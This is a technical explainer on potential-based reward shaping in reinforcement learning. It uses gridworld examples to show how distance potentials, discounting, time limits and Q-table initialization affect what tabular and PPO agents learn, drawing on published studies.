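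The sign of the potential also matters, because without bootstrapping, keeping a negative potential only penalises an agent that fails to reach the goal, while keeping a positive one rewards it. For example, suppose the potential is c(1 − m/12), where m is the Manhattan distance, except at the goal, where it is zero. An agent that waits at (6,7) for all 100 steps gets 0.34c, compared with 0.895 for taking a shortest route, so waiting becomes optimal if c is above about 2.7.

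Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off also makes the shaping reward depend on time. With the scaled negative potential, a bump at the start normally earns 0.01 but earns 1 on the last step. To an agent that cannot see the remaining time, this looks like random variation in the reward.

### Leaving out the discount factor

The two-sided progress bonus, with Φ = −cd, is potential-based shaping without the factor γ:

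Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s')

The part in brackets is potential-based, so any change in the optimal policy comes from the last term. If the potential lies between 0 and K and is zero in terminal states, that term adds at most (1 − γ)K per step and at most K over an episode of any length. The difference between two policies' returns can therefore change by at most K, so the policy that is optimal with the bonus loses at most K in task return. The same bound holds for potentials between −K and 0. If K is smaller than δ, the smallest gap in Q-value between an optimal action and a suboptimal one, no suboptimal action can become optimal.

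For a distance potential of −cm/12, the extra term is a penalty of less than 0.01c per step when γ = 0.99. On the open grid, this penalty does no harm at any value of c. With a pit at (2,1), falling in becomes optimal only when c exceeds about 17, which is a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary distance penalty.

Adding c to this potential gives c(1 − m/12), which is positive everywhere except at the start. If the designer then sets the potential to zero at the goal, an agent at (6,7) gets 0 for each push against the wall and 1 − 11c/12 for finishing, so staying forever becomes optimal when c exceeds 12/11, or about 1.09. At that threshold, the highest potential on the grid is exactly 1, and the shaping penalty for finishing cancels the goal reward of 1. The general bound therefore cannot be tighter. If the formula had included γ, adding c would not have changed the optimal policy.

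Wang and colleagues do not require the functions their language model writes to include the discount factor, and they do not claim that these functions leave the optimal policy unchanged. They add that even a bonus given only once can change which route is best.

### Potentials that depend on actions or time

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potential-based shaping to potentials Φ(s, a), which can express advice about particular actions. The shaped Q-value is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that, to remain optimal, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. Suppose the potential at the start of the open grid is 0.5 for a useful move and 0 for a bump. The Q-values of 0.895 and 0.886 become 0.395 and 0.886, so an agent that didn't add the potential back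 would prefer the bump to the move the potential favors.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that invariance also holds when the potential changes over time:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

The shaping term uses the potential as it stands when the agent leaves s and as it stands when the agent reaches s'. An agent that maps a maze as it explores can therefore update its distances. Suppose the potential is −d, and the agent moves from (3,6), where d is 5, to (3,7), where it expects d to be 4. On arriving, it finds the wall and revises the distance to 16. The correct shaping reward for this step is 0.99 × (−16) + 5 = −10.84. If the program used the old distance when the agent arrived and the new one when it next departed, the two potentials would not cancel, and the agent would get an extra 11.88 for finding the wall.

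The same error can occur when a program stores experience and later recalculates only one of the two potentials. Bahrpeyma also warns that if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, the proof covers a larger process that includes those estimates, so it does not automatically guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same in the original task.

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a time-varying potential without discounting in a trading task. The potential comes from a mathematical solution of a simplified game with no limits on trading speed. It is zero at the end of each episode, so shaping adds the same constant to every episode's return and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Across five matched pairs of PPO agents, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that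 this shaping improved learning.

### Agents that see only part of the grid

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents saw a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area of a 9 × 9 map, while the program calculated the potential from the whole map. The invariance result still applies because the telescoping sum depends only on the path, whatever information the agent used to choose it. Apart from any time-limit error, shaping subtracts the average starting potential from every policy's expected return, so the best policy available to an agent with a limited view stays the same.

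Other researchers have extended the result to potentials that use more than the agent's current position. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) with the extension to partially observable tasks, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a proof for potentials based on the full history of visited states.

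A limited view can still make the shaped returns harder to learn. Two places may give the agent identical observations but lie at different distances from the goal, so their potentials differ. PPO's critic, a second network that estimates future return, must then estimate V(s) − Φ(s) from observations that don't fully determine Φ(s).

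## How does a distance potential speed up learning in an open grid?

For an agent that learns a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting from a better table. In an open grid, a simple function of the Manhattan distance is close to the values the agent would otherwise have to learn from scratch. The agent can then tell a useful move from a wasted one after trying each once, long before it first reaches the goal.

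### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents with the same learning rate α. One starts from a table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both agents learn from the same sequence of steps, each entry changes by the same amount in both tables.

The proof is by induction. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change in an entry so far, which is zero for both agents before the first step. Suppose the changes have matched up to now, and the next step leads from s to s' with task reward r. Q-learning changes the entry by α times an error, the part of the update rule in square brackets. For the agent with shaping, the error is

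r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

For the agent with the raised table, it is

r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'), and the two agents' errors are equal. The changes therefore still match after the step. For example, suppose the potential is the unscaled Manhattan one and the first step is from (1,1) to (2,1). The shaped agent's error is 1.11, all from the shaping reward. The other agent's error is 0.99 × (−11) + 12 = 1.11. With α = 0.1, the shaped agent's entry rises from 0 to 0.111, and the other agent's rises from −12 to −11.889.

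To behave identically, the agents must also use the same rule for choosing actions, and that rule must depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, because their tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking it except for occasional random moves, and softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability. A rule such as "explore whenever the highest Q-value is below 0.5" would break the equivalence. A non-zero potential at the goal would also break it, because programs normally fix the value of a terminal state at zero.

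The result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to versions of both that pass rewards back over several steps. It does not cover PPO, which adjusts its policy directly. When values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values and leaving the rewards unchanged. He warns that a badly chosen potential can make the agent take far longer to find the goal.

### The ideal potential

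If shaping acts like a set of starting values, the best potential should be the correct values. Ng and colleagues pointed out that setting Φ(s) to V*(s), the optimal expected return from s, makes the optimal value of every state zero in the shaped task. The shaped Q-values are then

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V*(s)

The shaped action value is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent whose table starts at zero already has the right values for the optimal actions and only has to learn that the others are worse.

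In an open grid with four moves, a designer can closely approximate V* from the Manhattan distance m to the goal, without training an agent. If every move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, V* is exactly −m. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, V* is 0.99ᵐ⁻¹, which falls from 1 beside the goal to 0.895 at the far corner of the 7 × 7 grid. The linear function 1 − 0.01(m − 1) differs from it by less than 0.006 over this range.

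Using Euclidean distance in the same formula guides the agent less well, especially along the edges. The step from (1,6) to (1,7) barely shortens the straight-line distance to the goal, so its shaping reward exceeds that for a bump by only 0.0008, compared with 0.0099 with Manhattan distance.

### The first episodes on the 7 × 7 grid

The table gives the reward for each kind of move from (2,1), which is 11 moves from the goal. With α = 0.1 and all Q-values starting at zero, trying a move for the first time changes its Q-value by a tenth of the reward shown.

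| Move from (2,1) | No potential | Φ = 1 − 0.01(m − 1) | Φ = V* | Φ = −m/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or up, closer | 0 | +0.001 | 0 | +0.092 |
| Down, into the edge | 0 | −0.009 | −0.009 | +0.009 |
| Left, further away | 0 | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.073 |

Without a potential, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action and breaks ties at random moves randomly until it first reaches the goal, which takes about 250 moves on average. It also moves randomly for most of the second episode.

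Now the agent has the potential 1 − 0.01(m − 1), with zero at the goal. If it first tries to move down from (1,1) and bumps into the edge, the entry for that move becomes −0.0009. The other three entries are still zero, so the agent tries one of those moves instead. Suppose it moves right, and that entry becomes 0.0001. At (2,1) it might try left, which takes it back to the start and leaves an entry of −0.0019. From the start it moves right again, because that entry is now the highest, and at (2,1) it chooses among the three moves it has not tried.

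Under this potential, the entry for a useful move never falls below zero, while the entry for a wasted move becomes negative the first time the agent tries it. The agent therefore makes each wasted move at most once during training. The grid has 82 possible steps back and 26 possible bumps, or 108 wasted moves in all. A step back adds two moves, because the agent has to regain the lost cell, and a bump adds one. These mistakes add at most 190 moves, fewer than the unshaped agent needs on average to reach the goal once.

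The potential −m/12 separates useful moves from wasted ones more sharply, but it also gives a bump a positive entry, so the agent may then prefer bumping to moves it has not tried. The next section covers the potential's scale and offset, which cause this problem.

### The grid experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested distance potentials on square grids with the start and goal in opposite corners. Every step cost 1, there was no discounting, and the episode ended at the goal. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal got about 0.8 cells closer per step. From distance m it needed roughly m/0.8 steps, which suggested the potential

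Φ₀ = −m/0.8

On a 7 × 7 grid, Φ₀ is −15 at the start. If the random direction is equally likely to be any of the four, an agent that always heads for the goal advances an average of between 0.75 cells per step, along the edges that meet at the goal, and 0.9, at the starting corner. No policy can average more than 0.9, so the true value at the start is between −16 and −13.3, and Φ₀ is a close estimate.

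The experiment compared Φ₀ with 0.5Φ₀ and with no shaping. Away from the edges, the average reward for each attempted move is as follows.

| Attempted move | No shaping | 0.5Φ₀ | Φ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

The half-strength potential thus provides half the difference between a good move and a bad one, and leaves the agent to learn roughly half of each state's value. Even without shaping, this task gives the agent more feedback than a single reward at the goal would. If the table starts at zero, the value of each move the agent tries falls below the values of untried moves, which pushes it to explore.

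In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal alone would be a poor guide here, so the potential was based on the number n of subgoals already completed:

Φ₀ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here t is the estimated number of steps to the goal, and the 0.5 comes from assuming the agent is halfway to its next subgoal. The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate.

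Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, list this work among the experimental studies that showed faster learning. They add that researchers had barely analysed which shaping rewards speed up learning and which delay it.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Laud and DeJong explain the speedup by the reward horizon, the number of steps H an agent must look ahead before it can identify the best first action from the rewards it has seen. The agent needs to be able to do this only in states that an optimal policy visits, and random variation in the rewards must be small enough for it to tell the best action from the others. On the 7 × 7 grid with a single reward at the goal, a Manhattan potential reduces the horizon at the start from 12 to 1.

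One algorithm tries every policy of length H in each new state and keeps the best first action. With A actions and up to k possible outcomes per action, there are at most kᴴ⁻¹Aᴴ policies to try. The 7 × 7 grid has four actions and no randomness, so shaping reduces this limit from 4¹², or about 17 million, to 4 by reducing H from 12 to 1. The number of episodes grows exponentially with H but does not depend on the total number of states. However, the algorithm needs to know H in advance, and ordinary Q-learning does not search in this way.

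To test the idea on Q-learning, Laud and DeJong trained a simulated two-legged walker with a shaping reward they already knew worked well. The walker received this reward after every action, every 5 actions, every 15 actions, or never. Its average distance first reached 11 m after 1,400, 2,700, 4,500 and 7,000 episodes, respectively. This order fits the theory, but the growth in episodes is far from exponential. Delay was also confounded with total shaping reward, which fell as the delay grew because the walker received the average of each interval's shaping rewards, not their sum.

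### Which states the agent can rule out

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) measures the benefit of shaping as a reduction in regret, the total return that an agent loses during training compared with an optimal policy. It assumes that the designer has an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value V* and a factor β such that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. The agent builds a model of the environment from experience and gives itself bonuses for trying unfamiliar actions, rather than adding a potential difference to its reward. Ṽ sets the size of these bonuses, and βṼ(s) caps the value that the agent can assign to a state.

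The limit lets the agent drop an action without exploring what lies beyond it. Suppose an episode on the 7 × 7 grid lasts 30 steps and the agent receives 1 for each step it spends at the goal. From the start, it can collect at most 18. After a bump, it can collect at most 17, so a limit equal to the true value rules the bump out. A limit that is 50% too high gives 25.5 after the bump, which is more than 18, so it rules out no actions here.

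The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states that the agent cannot rule out, so ruling out half of those states reduces the term by about 29%. The reduction is larger in mazes with large useless regions. When the start and goal are at opposite corners of an open grid, every cell lies on some shortest route, so the agent cannot rule out any cell entirely, only arriving at it late.

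In simulations, the agent with both changes had the lowest regret in an open grid, a single corridor and a double corridor whose right half was a dead end. The gain was much larger in the double corridor than in the single one. Errors in Ṽ did little harm in the open grid until they became very large, but they slowed learning considerably in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal.

Gupta and colleagues created these errors by multiplying V* in each state by an independent random factor, whereas a distance that ignores walls is wrong over whole regions. Manhattan distance still satisfies their assumption with β = 1, even in a maze, because it never exceeds the shortest path and so a value calculated from it is never too low. Adding the same distance to Q-learning as a potential does not protect against walls in this way.

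### What random play already reveals

The reward horizon makes a sparse open grid look almost impossible to learn, which it is not. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain why. They studied a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with several random playouts to the end of the episode, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average return. It then moves on to the next time step. If it needs n playouts per sequence and there are A actions, the effective horizon is

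H = k + log_A n

for the k that makes H smallest. With episodes of T steps, the algorithm needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience. The theory assumes a deterministic environment and ignores an agent's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones.

In an empty room, k = 1 is enough, because random play reaches the goal more often from cells closer to it. For MiniGrid's empty rooms without shaping, the table compares two predictions with the number of steps PPO took to find an optimal policy. The planning window, which is close to the reward horizon, is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.

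| Room | Planning window | Steps predicted from window | Steps predicted from effective horizon | Steps PPO needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 5 | 2.4 million | 60,000 | 1,020 |
| 6×6 | 7 | 22 million | 120,000 | 2,050 |
| 8×8 | 11 | 1.8 billion | 270,000 | 15,700 |
| 16×16 | 27 | 7.6 × 10¹⁶ | 59 million | 178,000 |

Both predictions are too high, the planning window's by a factor of more than 10¹¹ in the largest room. The study covers 155 tasks, including Atari and other video games, and PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them. Among those 95, the rank correlation with PPO's training time was 0.81 for the effective horizon and 0.69 for the planning window. A distance potential in an open grid should therefore save far less time than a cut in the reward horizon from 12 to 1 suggests.

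Laidlaw and colleagues then tested whether the effective horizon could predict the effect of shaping. They made 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks, with potentials based on the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles, the number of open doors, and the number of objects the agent had picked up. They added Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, without the factor γ, even though they trained PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network) on these tasks with γ = 0.99.

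This prediction depends on the potential at the end of a playout. If that final potential were always zero, shaping would add the same amount to every playout from a given state and could not change the effective horizon. Shaping can change it here because the formula keeps the final potential, so playouts that miss the goal score higher if they end near it. Q-learning benefits even when the final potential is zero, because it learns from each step before the episode ends.

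The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the planning window, the correlation was lower for PPO, at 0.20, but higher for DQN, at 0.70. The published results pool all three potentials, so they give no separate figure for distance.

The study also included predictions that do not depend on the reward, and their errors indicate how large the effect of shaping was. These predictions imply no change from shaping, and they were typically off by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so shaping typically changed training time, up or down, by no more than those factors. However, the comparison covers only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping. It leaves out any task that an agent could learn only with the potential, where the benefit would have been greatest.

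## Why can an accurate distance still slow learning?

A distance potential can rank every cell of a grid correctly and still give a step a reward with the wrong sign. On the 7 × 7 grid, the potential −m/12 rewarded pushing against the edge. Early in training, the agent compares its latest move with entries still at their starting values, so the sign of a reward can matter more than its rank.

### What the agent earns by standing still

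Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into progress and a per-step term:

F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

An agent that stays where it is makes no progress, so it receives only the second part, the per-step term. Since γ − 1 is negative, this term is a bonus where the potential is negative and a penalty where the potential is positive.

With the potential −m/12 and γ = 0.99, a Q-learning agent at (2,1) that first pushes against the edge will keep pushing, because that move's Q-value is the only one above zero. If the agent never tried another move, this value would climb towards 0.917. After 11 pushes with α = 0.1, it is higher than the 0.0092 a useful move would have after its first update. Even if a random move then takes the agent to the right, it will go back to pushing on its next visit to (2,1).

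The bonus also accumulates over an episode. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, an agent that stays as far from the goal as it started collects 3.24 from the per-step term by the 324-step limit, while a successful 20-step episode yields about 0.1. The shaping rewards still cancel when discounted and summed over the whole episode, as the theorem requires. But PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of an episode, and it may rescale the rewards according to their size.

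Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states turns the per-step bonus into a penalty. It also reduces the reward for reaching the goal, from 1.083 to 0.083 on the 7 × 7 grid. In MiniGrid, some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs failed to learn even after this shift, so the per-step term does not explain every failure.

Sign errors become more common on larger grids and with stronger discounting. The table shows the shaping rewards on an open 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95, where the start is 48 moves from the goal.

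| Move | Φ = −m, 40 cells away | Φ = −m, 5 cells away | Φ = 48 − m, 40 cells away | Φ = 48 − m, 5 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer | +2.95 | +1.20 | +0.55 | −1.20 |
| Into the edge or staying put | +2.00 | +0.25 | −0.40 | −2.15 |
| Further away | +1.05 | −0.70 | −1.35 | −3.10 |

In every column, moving toward the goal earns 0.95 more than standing still, which earns 0.95 more than moving away. But the negative potential gives an agent 40 cells from the goal a positive reward for moving away, and the positive potential gives an agent near the goal a negative reward for moving closer.

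Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, worked out where the signs change for a potential that rises by 1 with each useful step. If the potential is positive, a useful step from a state with potential n earns a reward of at least zero only if

n ≤ γ/(1 − γ)

The limit is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 19 for γ = 0.95, and a potential of 1,000 requires a γ of about 0.999. If the potential is negative, every useful step earns a positive reward, but so does standing still. Stepping away from the goal also earns a positive reward when the agent's distance from the goal, in cells, exceeds the same limit.

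These errors do not slow learning equally. Suppose the Q-table starts at zero. If all the rewards in a cell are negative, the agent tries each move before it repeats one, and then it prefers the useful ones. If all the rewards are positive, it can settle on whichever move it tries first. Grześ tested a positive and a negative potential on a chain of 128 states with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal. He reports results only for the positive one because training with the negative one did not converge.

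Without discounting, the per-step term disappears. Grześ found that the positive and negative forms then performed identically on a chain of 64 states and in two mazes, and that both performed better than no shaping. On the chain, where the distance is an almost perfect guide, multiplying the shaping reward by 10,000 did not slow learning.

### Matching the rewards to the starting table

A table need not start at zero, and an ordinary step may have a task reward of its own. Müller and Kudenko extended the sign conditions to cover both. Let r be the task reward for an ordinary step and Q_init the starting value of every entry. The first time the agent tries a move, its entry and the highest entry in the new state are both Q_init, so the entry changes by

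α [r + F + γQ_init − Q_init]

It rises if r + F is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init and falls if r + F is smaller. For two neighbouring states s and s', where s' has the higher potential, good guidance therefore requires

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init, for the step towards the goal

r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s') < (1 − γ)Q_init, for the step back

r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q_init, for standing still

The last step of an episode needs its own condition. Terminal states have a value and a potential of zero, so the Q-table entry for reaching a goal with reward R rises only if R − Φ(s) is greater than Q_init. (Müller and Kudenko have (1 − γ)Q_init on the right-hand side, which makes no difference when Q_init is zero.) If the table starts at zero and the goal reward is 1, Φ(s) must be below 1.

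The potential 12 − m on the 7 × 7 grid breaks this condition. An agent that enters the goal from (6,7) receives 1 − 11 = −10, and with α = 0.1 the entry for that move drops to −1. A push against the edge from the same cell lowers its entry to only −0.011, so after its first success the agent favors pushing against the edge over entering the goal.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) apply this limit to a potential learned from a model's pairwise comparisons of images. They map the learned score to the range from 0 to 1 and multiply it by 0.9, so that reaching a goal worth 1 always earns a positive reward.

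Reaching any other terminal state should lower the entry, which requires r − Φ(s) to be less than Q_init. Together, the two conditions restrict the potential to a range of width R − r. If every step gives a reward of −1, including the step into the goal, R equals r and no potential satisfies both conditions. Rescaling the potential cannot help, because the difference between reaching the goal and ending elsewhere has to come from the task reward.

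### Shifting the potential

Instead of changing the starting table, which is difficult with a neural network, a designer can add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the reward for each ordinary step by b. Müller and Kudenko choose

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

Then r + b equals (1 − γ)Q_init and cancels the right-hand side of the three conditions for ordinary steps. The original F then only has to be positive for a step towards the goal, negative for a step back, and zero or negative for standing still.

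If ordinary steps have no task reward, the constant added to the potential is −Q_init. The agent then learns as if its Q-table had started at zero, by Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values. The constant also corrects the last step.

A step penalty makes the last step harder to correct. With r = −1, γ = 0.95 and a table that starts at zero, b is 1 and the constant is −20, which is the return of an agent that receives −1 per step forever. The agent in effect starts out expecting never to finish, so a step into any terminal state earns an extra 20, whether or not that state is the goal.

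### The grid tests

Müller and Kudenko tested the shift with Q-learning on an open square grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners and γ = 0.95. They used a Manhattan potential, which reflects the exact number of steps to the goal on such a grid. Episodes lasted at most 250 steps and training runs at most 250,000, which allowed at least 1,000 episodes per run. The learning rate was 0.1, and the agent chose a random action 5% of the time. One version of the task gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, and the other gave −1 on every step. The table shows the shift b that the formula prescribes.

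| Task reward | Q_init = −1 | Q_init = 0 | Q_init = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 otherwise | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −1 on every step | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

With the goal reward, the agent converged to the optimal policy only when the shift matched the starting value. With every other shift tested, its performance did not improve during training, although the potential ranked every cell correctly. A mismatch of 0.05 per step is enough to prevent improvement because the shaping reward for a useful step far from the goal can be much smaller than that.

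The result was less reliable with the step cost. Again only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within the training budget, but each of the five runs either converged very quickly or not at all. In the runs that failed, the agent kept moving in and out of a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

The extra reward of about 20 explains this behaviour. Because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, an agent that runs out of time gets the same large bonus for its last move. The agent does not observe how much time is left, and it learns to repeat that move. They suggest longer episodes, which give the agent a better chance of finding the goal before time runs out. Keeping the usual potential at the time limit and bootstrapping would remove the bonus.

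Some runs with the wrong shift began to improve towards the end of training. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the exploration that a step cost encourages.

In a separate test, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function V* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. The agent did not converge within 100,000 steps when the table started at −1 or at 1. With V* as the potential, no move earns more than zero, so if the table starts at 1, the entry for each move falls when the agent first tries it, even if the move is correct. If the table starts at −1, the entry for a useless move can rise. For example, a push against the edge earns −(1 − γ)V*(s), and its entry rises if this is greater than −(1 − γ), which is true wherever V* is below 1, in every cell except the two next to the goal.

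Starting the entries at zero led to fast convergence, but the agent took much longer to perform steadily. An optimal move earns zero under this potential, so its entry stays equal to those of untried moves. When a random action takes the agent off its usual route, it may have to choose between a good move and untried moves with the same value. The paper reports that starting at 0.01 solved the problem, but by its reasoning the starting value should be slightly below zero. An optimal move raises its entry on the first try if the entry starts at −0.01, but lowers it if the entry starts at 0.01.

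The shift also mattered when a neural network replaced the table. Müller and Kudenko trained DQN on two control tasks whose potentials were not distances to a goal, with ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1, which cancels the penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, any b above zero kept performance near zero, while the shifts at or below zero sped up learning. The researchers did not try to match b to the networks' initial values, which vary from state to state and change during training even for states the agent has not visited.

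### When Euclidean distance fails in an open grid

Even without walls, Euclidean distance can give the shaping reward the wrong sign where Manhattan distance does not. On the 7 × 7 grid, let the potential be D − d, where D is the distance to the goal from the start and d is the distance from the current cell, and let γ be 0.95. An agent at (1,6) is six columns and one row from the goal. Moving up to (1,7) puts it in the goal's row and follows a shortest route.

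| | Manhattan | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before and after | 7 → 6 | 6.08 → 6 |
| Potential before and after | 5 → 6 | 2.40 → 2.49 |
| Progress | +1.00 | +0.08 |
| Per-step term | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Shaping reward | +0.70 | −0.04 |

The Manhattan potential rises by 1, which more than offsets the penalty for the move. The Euclidean potential rises by only 0.08, too little to offset it, so an agent whose value table starts at zero learns to avoid the move after trying it once.

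The grid has 82 useful steps, not counting moves into the goal. The Euclidean potential gives a negative reward to 10 of them, and the Manhattan potential to none. In all 10 cases, the agent is one row or column out of line with the goal and at least two cells away along the other axis. It still has another useful move that earns a positive reward, so the error narrows its choice of routes without preventing it from reaching the goal. At (1,6), for example, moving right earns +0.81.

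Multiplying the potential by a positive constant doesn't change these signs, because it scales progress and the per-step term equally, but a larger grid can flip them. On the 25 × 25 grid, even the Manhattan potential 48 − m gives a negative reward for every useful step that ends fewer than 28 moves from the goal.

Müller and Kudenko show that some errors are unavoidable if the potential varies continuously. When the potential is positive, any step that raises it by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. When the potential is negative, a small enough step in the wrong direction earns a positive one. A robot that moves a few millimetres between decisions is therefore more exposed to this problem than an agent that moves a whole grid cell at a time.

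### Exponential potentials

The positive potential D − m fails near the goal because the per-step charge grows with the potential while the progress per step stays the same. In an exponential potential, both grow in proportion. With Manhattan distance, it can take the form

Φ(s) = k⁻ᵐ

where k is greater than 1. A step that reduces m by 1 then earns

F = (γk − 1)k⁻ᵐ

This is positive at every distance if k is greater than 1/γ. Standing still and stepping back always earn a negative reward. Grześ derived the same condition in his thesis for potentials that shrink by a constant factor with each step away from the goal.

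If k is exactly 1/γ, the potential is γᵐ, which is proportional to the optimal value on an open grid with a reward only at the goal. Useful moves then earn zero, which causes the ties in the V* test. A slightly larger k breaks the ties.

Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, proposed exponential potentials for tasks with a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key and unlocking a door. These potentials depend on how many subgoals the agent has completed and never exceed the goal reward. They also calculated how many steps an agent can take after completing a subgoal, without further progress, before the discounted sum of its shaping rewards, starting with the one for that subgoal, becomes negative.

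With γ = 0.95 and a potential that rises by 1 per subgoal, the agent can spend 12 such steps after the second subgoal, one after the tenth and none after the twentieth. If the potential instead doubles at each subgoal, the number is always 12, so the agent has as much encouragement to explore late in a long plan as at the beginning.

On a large grid, however, an exponential potential is very small far from the goal. With k = 1.1 and γ = 0.95, a useful step earns 0.037 at a distance of two cells but less than 0.0005 at the start of the 25 × 25 grid. Even starting the table at 0.01 instead of zero would make that first useful step lower its entry, so the potential needs the right shift to work.

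Müller and Kudenko used an exponential potential in their shift experiments, with a base of 32 and a measure of closeness, scaled from 0 to 1, as the exponent. With γ = 0.95, this gives every useful step in an open grid a positive reward if the start is at most 67 moves from the goal. Larger bases made no difference to their results.

The method suits Manhattan distance better than Euclidean, because k must be large enough for the step that makes the least progress. On the 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.95, a k just above 1.05 is enough for Manhattan distance. Euclidean distance needs about 1.86, because the step from (1,6) to (1,7) brings the agent only 0.08 closer to the goal. The potential at the start is then about 0.005 with Euclidean distance, compared with 0.54 with Manhattan, so the rewards for the first steps are much smaller.

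### Scaling the reward for a running robot

Another way to remove the per-step term is to leave the discount factor out of the shaping reward. Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), where they trained a simulated two-legged robot to run. The robot made 100 decisions per second, so its posture changed little between decisions. Including the discount factor could make learning unstable. Omitting it made training faster and much more stable, but strict policy invariance no longer held.

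The basic reward mainly encouraged matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The researchers compared this reward with two versions that also encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 m and symmetrical legs. One version rewarded posture at every step, and the other used the same formulas as potentials, rewarding changes in posture. They trained each version ten times with PPO.

Potentials brought only a marginal gain in speed, but the results varied less between runs. The variance in the final basic reward was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct posture rewards and 2.025 with neither.

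The difference was larger when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based versions performed well over a much wider range of weights. With large direct rewards, the robot held the rewarded posture even when that made it run worse. This was especially true of the reward for staying upright, since a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. Even at the tuned weights, the robot trained with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the target, while the robot trained with potentials averaged 0.639 m and earned a slightly higher basic reward.

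## What happens when a wall blocks the straight line?

In the walled 7 × 7 grid, the wall fills column 4 except for a gap at row 1, so an agent starting at (1,1) has to move right four times before it can climb towards the goal. Manhattan and Euclidean distance both reward a first step up as much as a first step right, but the step right reduces the shortest-path distance to the goal by one move, while the step up increases it by one.

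After the first step right, moving up reduces the Euclidean distance more than moving right, even though the gap is to the right. At (3,1), next to the gap, moving up shortens the straight line by 0.81 and moving right shortens it by 0.50. Both moves reduce the Manhattan distance equally. An agent that picks at random among the moves that would reduce the Manhattan distance if the wall were ignored gets through the gap one time in eight. The other seven times, it ends up in the pocket at (3,7), and the way out is six steps down column 3.

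| | (3,7) | (3,6) | (3,5) | (3,4) | (3,3) | (3,2) | (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Euclidean | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Shortest path | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

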